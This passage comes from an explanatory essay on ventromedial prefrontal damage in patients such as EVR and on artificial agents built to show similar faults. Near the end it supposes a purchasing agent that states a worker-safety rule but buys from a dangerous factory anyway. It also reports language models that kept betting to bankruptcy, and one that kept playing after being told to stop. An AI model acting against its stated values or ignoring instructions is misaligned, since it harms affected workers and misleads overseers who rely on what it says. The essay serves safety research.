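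In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested whether EVR had forgotten how people are supposed to behave. They asked him to suggest ways out of awkward social situations, predict consequences, and reason about moral dilemmas. He performed normally. In *Descartes' Error*, Damasio describes a patient called Elliot, who is generally taken to be the same man. In one of these sessions, Elliot came up with a series of sensible options and then said he still wouldn't know what to do.

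Not every patient has such good social knowledge. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports problems with the knowledge itself in a group of 20. Schneider and Koenigs also cite research in which patients given problems such as being unable to pay a restaurant bill thought of fewer workable solutions than other people did. Patients tend to do worse as tests become more like real life. In one test, people had to run a list of errands in an actual shopping centre, and those with ventromedial damage were inefficient and broke the rules.

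### The Iowa Gambling Task

In 1994 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues published a card game that reproduced the patients' difficulties in the laboratory. The player starts with $2,000 in play money and turns over cards one at a time from four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a loss. The player doesn't know in advance what the decks contain or that the game will end after 100 cards.

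| Deck | Each card pays | Losses per ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players usually tried all the decks, preferred A and B at first because they paid more, and gradually moved to C and D. Patients with ventromedial damage kept going back to A and B.

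In a 1997 experiment with ten healthy players and six patients, Bechara's team also measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly from tension or excitement. After some losses, the healthy players began to sweat more just before they took a card from a bad deck. This started before they could say what was wrong with those decks. The patients never developed this response.

The researchers interrupted the game from time to time to ask the players what they thought was going on. Three of the healthy players never worked it out but chose well anyway. Three of the patients worked it out and correctly described which decks were bad, but kept choosing from them. This is a very clear laboratory example of knowing the better choice and not making it, although it rests on three people playing for pretend money.

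### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio's explanation is that we need emotion to make good decisions, because emotion lets past experience affect what we choose now. He calls the bodily reactions involved somatic markers. The hypothesis goes roughly like this:

1. When something good or bad happens to a person, their body reacts, for example with a faster heartbeat or a tight stomach.
2. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex learns to link that kind of situation with that kind of reaction.
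3. When the person later considers an option that would lead to a similar situation, this area triggers the reaction again. It can do so in the body itself or only in the parts of the brain that represent the body.
4. The reaction marks the option as attractive or dangerous, so the person rejects many bad options without having to analyse them.
5. After ventromedial damage, the person can still describe what an option would lead to, but the description no longer triggers a reaction.

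Bechara and Damasio distinguish emotional reactions to something that is happening, such as losing money, from reactions to the thought of it. They propose that ventromedial damage mainly affects reactions to the thought, rather than removing emotion altogether. This is similar to Byrnes's idea that learned predictors turn a complicated thought into a signal that innate circuits can respond to. If those predictors stopped working, thinking about going bankrupt would be no more unpleasant than thinking about something neutral.

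Critics have questioned whether bodily reactions guide the healthy players at all. In 2002 Sabrina Tomb and colleagues changed the game so that the good decks had the largest wins and losses. Players then sweated more before choosing from the good decks, and still chose them. Skin conductance may therefore reflect how much is at stake, not whether the deck is bad. Damasio's team replied that somatic markers can be positive as well as negative. That is consistent with the hypothesis, but it means we can't tell from skin conductance whether a marker is encouraging a choice or discouraging it.

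People with pure autonomic failure provide another test, because their nerves can no longer produce most of these bodily reactions. In 2004 Heims and colleagues found that such people played the game normally. The hypothesis allows for this, since the brain can simulate a reaction without the body. But if the hypothesis fits the results whether or not a bodily reaction occurs, measuring bodily reactions is not a good way to test it.

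Healthy players also know more than Bechara's team assumed. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked players more precise questions, such as how much they expected to win or lose from each deck. Players who chose well nearly always knew enough to justify their choices. Bechara and his colleagues replied that detailed questions might have prompted people to work out the answers, and that the hypothesis never required the knowledge to be unconscious.

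The second reply is fair, and the patients who chose badly despite knowing which decks were bad remain just as puzzling. But Maia and McClelland's result removes an important piece of evidence. If healthy players already know that a deck is bad, they may sweat because they know it, and the sweating may not help them decide.

### A failure to reverse

Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah suggested a simpler explanation of the patients' choices. Decks A and B seem best at the start, so a player has to reverse a preference that was reasonable when it formed. People with ventromedial damage are bad at reversing preferences in other tasks too. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that decks A and B produced heavy losses from the beginning, the patients did about as well as healthy players.

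The learning rule used for the juice and the light shows how this could happen. Suppose a player has turned eight cards from deck B and eight from deck D without a loss. With a learning rate of 0.2, B's learned value is about $83 and D's is about $42. The ninth card from B pays $100 but loses $1,250. The loss lowers B's value to about −$163, and the player moves to D. If the player learned from that loss at a tenth of the normal rate, B's value would fall to about $59, and B would still look better than D.

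On this account, the player follows the learned values, and the fault is that those values don't change when they should. The player could still give the right answer when asked, if the brain stores facts about the decks separately from the values that guide choice. The hospital robot that kept cleaning trolleys twice had the same problem.

Bechara and his colleagues answered that reversing a choice may depend on a somatic marker, a bad feeling that makes the person stop. They could also point to a version of the game in which the good decks were expensive at first and paid off later. The patients avoided those decks, so they weren't simply drawn to large payments. But this result doesn't contradict Fellows and Farah, because the early cards were misleading in that version too.

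The two explanations may therefore be closer than they first seem, because one describes what goes wrong and the other proposes how it happens. Fellows and Farah's explanation has the advantage of not depending on the disputed evidence about sweating.

### Whether the values survive

Schneider and Koenigs describe several experiments that suggest patients with ventromedial damage don't know what they like, as they should if their learned values survived the damage and merely failed to guide their choices. In one, people chose between pairs of things such as foods, colours and famous people, and the patients were less consistent than others. Someone might prefer red to blue and blue to green, but then choose green over red. It is hard to say what such a person's values are, let alone whether they are acting on them. However, other researchers have found that patients' ratings and choices were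 consistent.

In another experiment, people ate one food until they were full and then chose what to eat next. Most people avoid the food they have just filled up on, but the patients kept choosing it. This is a version of the devaluation test, and the patients failed it without extended training.

The damage doesn't affect every kind of value. In an experiment by Camille and colleagues, patients had trouble learning which of two decks paid better but no trouble learning which of two hand movements did. People with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes can also do badly at the gambling game, perhaps because they have trouble keeping track of it, but in a study of 344 people with brain damage, poor performance was most strongly associated with damage to the ventromedial area.

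Many of these patients seem to have lost some of their good values, or the ability to update them, and they retain best what they can put into words. The usual description of them as people whose good values no longer control their actions is therefore at best incomplete.

### Moral judgement after the damage

Psychologists have used dilemmas to test what these patients say about right and wrong. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) compared six of these patients with 12 people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. All six patients had prefrontal damage on both sides of the brain. Using interviews and reports from their families, a psychologist had rated their capacity for empathy, embarrassment and guilt as clearly reduced, in most cases severely.

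Each participant answered yes or no to 50 questions about what they would do. Some were not about morality, and some described harm at a distance, such as diverting a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five. The groups did not differ significantly on either kind. Another 21 described more direct harm, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

In eight of those 21, there was little reason to do the harm, as when a parent abandons a baby to avoid the trouble of looking after it. Every patient said no to all eight. In the other 13, the harm would prevent something worse. For example, a parent might smother a crying baby to save a group of people in hiding. The patients were much more likely than healthy people to say yes to these, with an odds ratio of 4.7. If a healthy person had a 20 per cent chance of saying yes, a patient would have about a 54 per cent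 chance.

Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on rules they could state, such as "don't hurt people" and "save as many as you can". When only one rule applies, following it gives the usual answer. When the two conflict, most people are also held back by how awful the act feels, but the patients are not. The eight easier cases support this, because healthy volunteers rated the acts in them as no less emotional than those in the 13 harder ones. The patients could apparently reject an upsetting act without being upset by it, as long as a rule clearly forbade it.

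In 2007, Ciaramelli and colleagues reported a similar result in a separate group of patients. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* describes later work in which Moretto and colleagues measured skin conductance during such dilemmas. Healthy people with stronger skin conductance responses were less willing to approve of the harm. The patients showed no such response before approving of it.

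In *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) asked nine patients with this damage, seven people with other brain damage and eight healthy people to rate other people's actions from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible). In one kind of story, a woman puts sugar in her friend's coffee believing it is poison, and the friend is fine. In another, she puts in poison believing it is sugar, and the friend is harmed.

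The patients judged the failed poisoning more permissible than either comparison group did. All nine judged failed attempts less harshly than accidents, the reverse of the usual pattern. They had noticed what the woman intended, because they still rated a failed attempt as worse than an innocent act that harmed nobody. But the intention counted for much less when nothing bad came of it. Young and colleagues think this is because intentions have to be imagined rather than seen, and ventromedial damage weakens emotional reactions to imagined things.

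These experiments show that the damage changes some of the moral judgements patients state, as well as their conduct. They don't show that patients care more than others about the general good, even though philosophers would call their answers utilitarian. In the Dictator Game, a person divides money with a stranger, who has to accept whatever they get. Krajbich and colleagues found that patients gave away 9 per cent on average. Someone who would smother one baby to save ten people but keeps nearly all the money has probably lost an objection to harm rather than become more concerned for strangers.

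Answers to dilemmas are also poor evidence of what a person would do. Participants in these studies didn't have to act on their answers, and few people will ever face a situation like the runaway boxcar. The stories by Young's team were more ordinary, but participants still only gave opinions.

### Effort for someone else

Newer experiments use much larger groups and measure what patients do for other people. *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* (Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 patients, 21 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 124 healthy people. On each trial, the participant chose between two symbols, one of which won points 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. Depending on the block, the points became money for the participant, money for a stranger or nothing.

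The patients reported no less empathy than the other groups. But they were worse than both at learning to win money for the stranger, relative to how well each group learned when nobody benefited. In the fitted learning model, better-than-expected results changed the patients' estimates too little when the money went to someone else. Unlike healthy people, the patients also learned no better for themselves than for nobody.

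In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024) gave 25 patients a choice between resting and squeezing hard to earn a reward. When the reward went to another person, patients squeezed less hard than either comparison group. Damage near the midline made people less willing to help, while damage further to the side made them more willing than people with damage elsewhere.

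Asking patients how much they care may be a poor way to measure their empathy. Schneider and Koenigs list lack of insight among the usual effects of the damage, and the families of the six patients in the moral dilemma study had noticed a striking loss of empathy. So a patient who reports normal empathy but does little for a stranger may have less empathy than they report, rather than values they fail to act on.

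### Damage in infancy

EVR had 35 years to learn how to treat people before his operation. In 1999, Iowa researchers described two young adults who had almost no time to learn this before their prefrontal damage. A vehicle ran over one, a girl, when she was 15 months old, and surgeons removed a tumour from the other, a boy, when he was three months old. Both seemed to recover well. They grew up in stable homes with educated parents, and their siblings did not share their behavioural problems.

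When the girl was three, her parents noticed that punishment had little effect on her. As a teenager she stole, lied and got into fights, and she had no friends. The boy had mild difficulties at school and much worse ones after he left, when nobody organised his days any more. As adults, both had normal intelligence but depended on their parents, couldn't keep a job and showed little sign of guilt.

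Like people injured in adulthood, they preferred the bad decks in the gambling game and didn't sweat before choosing them, although a sudden loud noise made them sweat normally. But when the researchers gave them social problems and moral dilemmas like those EVR had answered so well, they could think of few solutions and mostly reasoned about how to avoid punishment, which is typical of ten-year-olds. They seemed never to have learned the right answers, which EVR knew but didn't act on.

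A later Iowa study, described in the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014), found a similar contrast in a larger group. People injured at 16 or younger answered 50 questions about what they would do, and were more likely than any other group to approve of selfish acts, such as harming an annoying boss. Those injured before the age of five approved of the most such acts, those injured at school age approved of fewer, and those injured as adults approved of about as few as healthy people did.

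The early-injured group also approved of most acts that broke a rule to help others, such as lying to save people from physical harm. So they gave some weight to other people's welfare, but not enough when it conflicted with their own interests.

The researchers' explanation resembles Blair's account of how children come to dislike hitting. A boy who grabs toys learns from how other children and his parents react, and in time he also learns the rule against grabbing. He still has the rule if he loses the ventromedial area at 40, but if he loses it at age one, he learns much less from the same reactions.

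This makes it plausible that losing the evaluator during learning is worse than losing it afterwards, at least for morality. That is surprising, because young brains usually cope better with damage. Children who lose the whole left side of the cortex in infancy can grow up with language problems that are milder than the social problems these two had. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* cites two further studies in which earlier damage had milder effects on general thinking but worse effects on social and moral reasoning.

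But the evidence is weak. Two people can't show how common an outcome is, and a child who lost the same tissue and grew up kind would be much less likely to come to a neurologist's attention. The girl's damage was on both sides, while the boy's was only on the right and extended well beyond the ventromedial area. Both failed a puzzle that requires planning several moves ahead, so their poor answers about social problems may partly reflect trouble with planning.

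The link with age in the 2014 study is harder to attribute to a bias in who reaches a clinic, because that bias would have to be strongest for those injured youngest. But someone injured at two has also lived with the consequences longer than someone injured at twelve, including what parents and teachers came to expect of them. According to *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality*, the effects may not appear until later in life, when social demands increase, so a study that tests children too soon could miss them. The direction of the effect is probably right, but its size and the age at which the risk ends are still unknown.

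### Acquired sociopathy and psychopathy

In 1975 the neurologists Blumer and Benson called the personality change after frontal damage "pseudopsychopathy". Ten years later Eslinger and Damasio called EVR's condition "acquired sociopathy". Both names suggest that a brain injury can turn someone into a psychopath. But ordinary psychopathy starts earlier and, as *Pseudopsychopathy* (2006) points out, involves no obvious brain damage.

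Psychopathy and ventromedial prefrontal damage look alike in some laboratory results. Koenigs, Kruepke and Newman (2010), in *Economic decision-making in psychopathy*, had prisoners play the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and both get nothing if the other refuses. The six prisoners with high psychopathy scores and low anxiety accepted 17 per cent of $2 offers, compared with 56 per cent for the prisoners as a whole and 26 per cent for patients with ventromedial damage in an earlier study.

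The differences between these six prisoners and the seven patients were not statistically significant, but in groups that small only a very large difference would have been. In the Dictator Game the prisoners gave away 25 per cent and the patients 9 per cent, and that difference wasn't significant either. Similar choices can also have different causes. The usual explanation for the patients' choices is that they lose their temper at an unfair offer. Their irritability is one of the things the somatic marker hypothesis doesn't explain, because it predicts weaker emotional reactions.

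Another Iowa study compared the conditions more directly by asking patients, and their friends and relatives, about a wide range of psychopathic traits. In both sets of reports, people with ventromedial damage scored about the same as healthy people and people with brain damage elsewhere, except that they were more fearless than the healthy group. Friends and relatives did not report more callousness or manipulation, which suggests that acquired sociopathy is not simply psychopathy that began late.

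This result conflicts with the severe loss of empathy in the patients who answered the moral dilemmas. The groups may have differed, since all six of those patients had marked emotional problems, and studies of rare injuries can easily miss a moderate difference. But the result fits what the Iowa researchers had reported in 1999 about more than 25 people injured in adulthood, who seldom stole or attacked anyone and usually did more harm to themselves than to anyone else.

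People injured in infancy come closer to psychopathy. The Iowa team found that prisoners with psychopathy approved of selfish acts, as these patients did. Still, the two young adults from 1999 were impulsive and told obvious lies, whereas *Traumatic brain injury, neurobiology of aggression and antisocial behavior* associates psychopathy with aggression that serves a purpose. The name "acquired sociopathy" is therefore misleading for most people given that label. EVR made bad decisions about his own life, but little in his history suggests that he wanted to exploit anybody.

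### Counterparts in a brain-like AI

A brain-like AI could resemble EVR if it stored its knowledge of right and wrong separately from the values it uses to rank plans. Suppose a company's purchasing agent has learned not to buy from factories that endanger their workers, but a software update stops its planner from reading the learned value for worker safety. The agent's world model still contains the rule, so if an engineer asks about a dangerous factory, the agent correctly explains why nobody should buy there, yet it places an order when that factory offers a discount.

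As with the AI that kept running a needless safety check, engineers would have to test what the agent does. They could watch it place orders it takes to be real, just as psychologists learned more about patients by watching them run errands in a shopping centre than by interviewing them. Dilemmas in which two rules conflict might also help, since the patients' answers were abnormal only when rules conflicted.

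A different agent might have had the fault from the start of training and so never have learned to value worker safety. The young adults injured in infancy revealed their deficit by not knowing the right answers, but an AI that had read a great deal of human writing would know them. In conversation, this agent would therefore seem identical to the first. Reconnecting the planner would cure the first agent but wouldn't help the second, because it would have no learned value to connect. The engineers would have to repair its learning system and then retrain the agent on the situations it had failed to learn from.

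The danger of either fault depends on how much it affects. An agent that valued everything erratically would probably fail at its job, as EVR did, and its owners would soon notice. A fault confined to the values that concern other people would be much harder to spot, because the agent could still buy good parts at low prices. Deleting a single line of code could cause a fault that selective, though strokes and tumours seldom do.

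## Experiments that give artificial agents similar faults

Researchers have built artificial agents that seek "drugs", check things needlessly or gamble away their money, and have described them in psychiatric terms. If such an agent went wrong for the same reason as a patient, clinical research could help engineers predict the fault and repair it. But similar behaviour can have very different causes, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence of a shared cause.

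### A standard of evidence

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose that an experiment of this kind has to show three things:

1. The machine's history caused the change in its behaviour.
2. Nothing except a process that the machine shares with people explains the change.
3. The change fits one theory of the human process and does not fit that theory's rivals.

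The requirement about history is the easiest to meet, because a researcher can copy a machine exactly and put only one copy through the experience. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) did this with pairs of small language models. Both copies in a pair received the same rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its answers. That copy later learned a new task faster. Copies that got no reward signal learned about as fast as those given rewards they couldn't control, so the difference arose mostly because having control helped, not because lacking it did harm.

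Ruling out rival theories is harder, as Schulz and Scheuber illustrate with research on helplessness. In the 1960s Martin Seligman and Steven Maier found that dogs which had been unable to stop a series of shocks didn't try to escape later ones, even when they could. For decades, the accepted explanation was that the dogs had learned that nothing they did made a difference. But passivity might be the normal response to prolonged shock, and animals may learn to suppress it when they have control. Both theories predict the same behaviour in ordinary shock experiments. In 2005 Amat and colleagues tested the two theories by silencing part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats turned a wheel to end their shocks. These rats had no reason to learn that they were helpless, yet a day later they were as passive as rats that had never had control.

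Schulz and Scheuber sketch a similar test for compulsion. If an agent kept responding after the devaluation test had made its reward worthless, researchers would disable whatever links the cue directly to the response. The agent should then stop responding if its habits are too strong, but not if it has a poor record of which response earns which reward. Nobody has run the test, and it would work only on an agent whose habits and plans are in separate parts.

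### Why training text is a problem

Language models learn from human writing that includes psychiatry textbooks, questionnaires and patients' accounts. A model can therefore reproduce a disorder from descriptions of it, without having anything like the process that causes it in people. For example, *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) told three models to act as if they had prefrontal impairments, without changing anything inside them, and then gave them a card-sorting test. The models did worse in ways that resembled patients' performance.

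The problem remains when nobody asks the model to act. In 2025 Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 an anxiety questionnaire. Its score rose after it read a story about a traumatic event and fell after it then read a relaxation exercise. Schulz and Scheuber asked models from three other developers what a person would score after reading these texts, and the models correctly predicted the direction and size of both changes. So GPT-4 may just have given the answers that usually follow such a story. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 had nothing like anxiety, since a model with something like anxiety would probably give the same answers.

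When training has changed the model itself, there may be no such story for another model to read. Schulz and Scheuber suggest instead describing the training to a copy of the model that hasn't had it. If the description alone produces the same behaviour, the experiment can't show that the training did more than the description.

They then applied their standard to 43 published studies, including Schulz's. Eleven fully met the requirement about history and 25 partly met it. No study of a machine trained on text included a test that ruled out extrapolation from that text. Nine studies avoided the problem by design, mostly because their agents were not trained on text. Only three studies tested a psychiatric theory against its rivals, and none was conclusive. In one, on disorganised speech in psychosis, the results matched neither theory. Another, on depression, compared symptom counts without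 working out what each theory predicted. Schulz's study did not test whether a description of the training would have had the same effect.

Two language models rated the studies, and no human checked the ratings, so some may be wrong. The finding about training text is fairly reliable, though, because it is easy to tell whether a study ran one of these tests.

### A drug in the game of Snake

Agents that learn only by trial and error can't imitate descriptions of addiction. In an early experiment with such agents, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, added a drug to Snake, a game in which the player steers a snake around a board and loses if it hits a wall or itself. The snake started four squares long on a board of 64 squares. Eating a seed earned 20 points and made the snake one square longer. In the strongest version,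 eating a drug earned 120 points but made the snake eight squares longer.

The drug gives more points at once than a seed does, but it fills the board faster. A perfect player who filled the 60 empty squares by eating seeds would score 1,200 points, compared with only about 900 by eating drugs. Agents that trained with the drug scored lower than agents on which it had no effect, and Behzadan and colleagues took this as support for their account of addiction. But the agents ate only slightly more drugs than seeds, and the difference was not significant.

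Behzadan and colleagues also derived a condition that should guarantee addiction:

(k − 1)/γ > n² − L

Here k is the drug's reward divided by a seed's, γ is the discount, and the right-hand side is the number of squares that start empty. They wrote that their strongest drug met this condition, but with k = 6 and γ = 0.9, the left-hand side is about 5.6 and the right-hand side is 60. To meet the condition, the drug would have needed to be worth more than 55 seeds.

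Behzadan and colleagues based the study on Redish's model, but nothing in their agents kept the prediction error above zero. The drug was a large reward with a hidden drawback. The agents may simply have been poor players, and Behzadan and colleagues suggest that more exploration could solve the problem.

### Seven disorders in a grid world

*A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Prasad, 2026) reports a much larger set of experiments, with 1,375 runs. The agents learned to reach goals in small grid worlds. Prasad used seven settings, each of which could be turned up or down, to represent anxiety, mania, compulsive checking, depression, impulsivity, addiction and post-traumatic stress.

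To imitate addiction, the experiment gave agents a small bonus whenever they were on a square in the corner opposite the goal, and the bonus never shrank. Bonuses of 0.01 and 0.02 had almost no effect. At 0.05, the agents spent half their time on the square, and at 0.1, they spent 76 per cent of their time there and stopped pursuing the goal.

The agents were maximizing the reward they were given, although their behavior looks like addiction. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.05 at every step has a total discounted value of up to 5, while the goal gives its reward only once. The learned value can't rise beyond that limit, so the setting lacks the unbounded growth in value that is central to Redish's model, which Prasad cites as the basis for the setting. These agents are more like the sales agent whose company rewarded bad sales than like an agent with a corrupted error signal.

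Prasad found similar drug-seeking in a three-dimensional world where agents saw only pixels. Prasad reports in the main text that the drug didn't change how much the agents moved. But in the appendix, which reports fewer runs, forward movement fell from 73 to 47 per cent of actions at the smallest bonus, so the effect may be less specific than Prasad claims.

Checking was harder to produce. Prasad first penalised agents for being uncertain, but this rewarded decisiveness, so they checked less. A fixed bonus for returning to a checkpoint didn't work either. Agents ignored a small bonus, and with a large one they looped endlessly and never reached the goal.

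The design that worked halved the bonus each time the agent returned to check. If the first check earns 0.4, the next ones earn 0.2, 0.1 and so on, so the total stays below 0.8 and the agent eventually does better to move on. As the first bonus rose from 0.1 to 0.6, the checking rate rose from about zero to 29 per cent. Agents still completed the task except at the highest setting.

Prasad calls the halving "diminishing reassurance", after a theory of compulsive checking by the psychologist Stanley Rachman. But in Rachman's theory, diminishing reassurance helps explain why people keep checking, whereas here it lets the agent stop. The agent is also rewarded for each check, while many people with compulsions repeat acts they consider pointless. The failed designs may be more useful to engineers. They suggest that penalising uncertainty needn't cause checking, and that a reward for checking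 with no upper limit can take over an agent's behaviour completely, as it did for the hospital robot whose sensors never read zero.

Prasad wrote the drug-seeking and the checking into the reward function. When those settings were removed, agents that had been checking or sitting on the drug square stopped completely, a result Prasad had not written in. Agents that kept their settings went on checking at a rate of 23 per cent, or spent 68 per cent of their time on the drug square.

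The anxious agents had learned to avoid a valuable goal behind a corridor lined with lava, because they lost points whenever a threat was in view. After Prasad removed this penalty, they chose the valuable goal only 20 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for ordinary agents. A safer goal still gave them a small reward, so most never learned that the penalty was gone. Adding a reward for taking the corridor didn't help, because they never went there to collect it. Prasad then penalised the safe route and gradually withdrew that penalty. Afterwards the agents chose the valuable goal 93 per cent of the time, which may be an overcorrection.

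Prasad had only five agents in each group when he removed the settings, and the margin of error for the anxious group matches what one full recovery and four complete failures would produce. Recovery also doesn't divide neatly between distorted rewards and avoidance, because impulsive agents didn't recover and depressed ones recovered only partly. A simpler explanation is that an agent recovers if its behaviour lets it discover that things have changed. An agent finds out immediately when a drug square stops giving a reward, but gets no such signal from a safe route that still gives one.

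The agents also recovered differently than people do. The checking agents stopped checking as soon as the bonus ended, without the response prevention used to treat people with OCD. Prasad used a version of that treatment only on the avoidant agents. People also return to drugs after years without them.

By Schulz and Scheuber's standard, Prasad has good evidence that the settings caused the behaviour, and the agents had no text to imitate. But each setting represents one theory of a disorder, and Prasad didn't test that theory against a rival. Prasad also acknowledges that nobody has checked the labels against human or animal behaviour.

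### Language models at a slot machine

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six language models play a slot machine. The models started each game with $100 and could stop at any time. A bet won 30 per cent of the time and paid three times the stake, so the average loss was 10 cents per dollar bet. In some games every bet was $10, and in others the model chose an amount between $5 and $100. The table gives the share of games that ended in bankruptcy, from 1,600 games of each kind per model.

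| Model | Bets fixed at $10 | Bets chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 5.4% |

This comparison exaggerates the effect of choice. Losing $100 in $10 bets takes at least ten rounds, and with fixed bets every model stopped sooner than that on average.

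A fairer test gave LLaMA-3.1-8B one extra freedom at a time. The model went bankrupt in 2 per cent of games when the software staked $70 each round, and in 5 per cent when the model picked a stake of up to $70 at the start and had to keep it. When it could pick a new stake every round, it went bankrupt in 85 per cent of games, although its bets averaged only $31. The model usually quit at or soon after its first loss if it couldn't change its stake, but if it could, it always bet again after a first loss and played about 16 rounds. The danger seems to come from being able to change the stake after a loss, because that keeps the model in a losing game.

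Goals had a separate effect. In an investment game where every gamble lost money on average, telling the models to set their own targets raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19 to 36 per cent. The models often increased their targets as they played.

Lee and colleagues designed the losing games and the prompts, but they didn't reward the models for chasing losses. In that respect the behaviour emerged, unlike the drug-seeking of Prasad's agents. But the models were trained on a lot of text about gamblers who try to win their money back, and may have been imitating it. Schulz and Scheuber also point out that half the prompts mentioned possible hidden patterns, which suggests one of the mistaken beliefs that Lee and colleagues were looking for.

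Lee and colleagues tested whether models were copying their prompts by showing them an example game. A reckless example clearly raised the bankruptcy rate in only one of six comparisons, so the models weren't simply copying. They could still have been imitating gamblers in their training text.

Not knowing the odds explains part of the behaviour. When Lee and colleagues told the models that the game lost money and that stopping at once was best, bankruptcy with freely chosen bets fell from 32 to 2 per cent for Gemini and from 82 to 47 per cent for LLaMA. LLaMA often kept playing even after being told to stop, a little like the patients who kept choosing from decks they knew were bad. But it is a small model and may not have made much use of the advice.

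Playing never changed the models' weights, the internal numbers set by training, so the models didn't become addicted in any lasting sense. A model that had just lost everything would start a new conversation exactly as before. Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only to describe a pattern of choices and make no claim about craving.

The researchers also examined the internal activity of Gemma and LLaMA just before each bet. In the slot machine game, this activity predicted about 17 per cent of the variation in how aggressively Gemma bet and 11 per cent for LLaMA, after controlling for the money left and the round number. But shifting the activity in the direction that predicted aggressive betting did not change the bets.

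Lee and colleagues did change the models' bets using a different direction, calculated from the average difference in activity between unusually bold and unusually cautious bets. Adding it made the models bet more, and removing it reduced bets by about 4 per cent of the balance for Gemma and 5 per cent for LLaMA. Activity that reveals a fault may therefore not cause it, which is also a common problem in interpreting brain scans. Because this direction came from the betting itself, it doesn't show whether the models bet for anything like a gambler's reasons.

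### Removing a social or evaluative part

Psychopathy and prefrontal damage suggest another kind of experiment, in which researchers remove something from a working agent. No one seems to have published a study of how an agent trained with a social reward changes after the reward is removed.

Yoshida and Man compared agents that shared their partner's hunger with agents that never did. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) describes an agent that weighs another agent's estimated reward against its own. If its selfishness setting is 1, it gives the other agent's reward no weight and becomes an ordinary learner. These designs show how to leave out a social drive, but not what happens to an agent that loses one after learning to help.

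The experiment closest to psychopathy is *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026), which strengthened features inside a language model that are associated with the Dark Triad personalities. The model's score for caring about others fell from 5 to 4, while it kept most of its ability to recognise emotions. But simply telling the model to play such a character lowered the score more, to 1.83. The internal change may therefore have brought out a character the model had learned from text, rather than removing something it needed in order to care.

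Researchers have tried removing an internal feature from many models in only one case. *The Pain Axis* (2026) reports that removing a direction associated with pain made no difference in 24 of 25 language models. These models weren't showing distress to begin with, so there was little to change.

Several experiments have imitated effects of prefrontal damage. In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022), an agent learned to go to whichever of two places a cue indicated. When the researchers disabled one of its two networks, the agent ignored the cue, much as some patients fall back on familiar actions despite instructions. However, the disabled network handled the current goal rather than the value of each option.

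*The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) instead adds a signal. The researchers fed a stored emotional signal back into a small language model that had to choose between a safe path and a dangerous one. The signal affected the choice only above a certain strength. Below that, the model's preferences for the colour blue and for the first option outweighed the signal.

*Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a reason not to infer damage from behaviour. Its agents preferred the bad options in a version of the Iowa Gambling Task, as patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage do. The researchers had not removed any part of the agents, only limited how complex they could be. The simplest agents learned about the gains and neglected the losses.

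An agent that resembles EVR may already exist. Schulz and Scheuber cite a 2026 study of how language models value rewards, by Honarmand and colleagues, as an example of an internal change that altered a model's choices but left its skills intact. However, Honarmand and colleagues were trying to reproduce anhedonia, a loss of interest or pleasure, not poor judgement or indifference to others.

The missing social experiment would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could train Yoshida and Man's agents to share food, delete the partner's hunger from the reward function, and measure how long the sharing lasted. Deleting it at different points in training would also allow a rough comparison with people injured in infancy and in adulthood.

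### From patient to machine

Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018), in *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*, wrote that it is "not hard to conclude" that AI with human-like cognitive functions may also be prone to psychological disorders. To predict from a particular patient how a particular AI would behave, one needs at least four premises, and there is an objection to each:

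1. A fault in one part of the patient's motivation system causes the behaviour. Researchers still disagree about which part is at fault in psychopathy, addiction and OCD, and a stroke or tumour usually damages more than one.
2. The AI has a part that does the same job. A brain-like AI would have a reward function and learned values, but it would have social drives or a drive to guard against hidden dangers only if someone built them in.
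3. That part can fail in the same way. Heroin acts on receptors that software doesn't have, so engineers need to identify a cause that could occur in a machine, such as a missing reward or a bug that keeps the prediction error positive.
4. The rest of the AI would react to the fault as the rest of the person does. People have bodies that adapt to drugs, and they have other needs and relationships. An AI might have none of these, and Prasad's checking agents recovered far more easily than most patients do.

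If each of the four premises had a 70 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all four were true would be only 24 per cent. Experiments on machines can help with the last two premises by showing which faults are possible and what follows from them, but they can't establish what is wrong with a patient. As Schulz and Scheuber note, a match between a machine's behaviour and a patient's would show only that a process is enough to produce the behaviour in that machine, and people might behave the same way for another reason.

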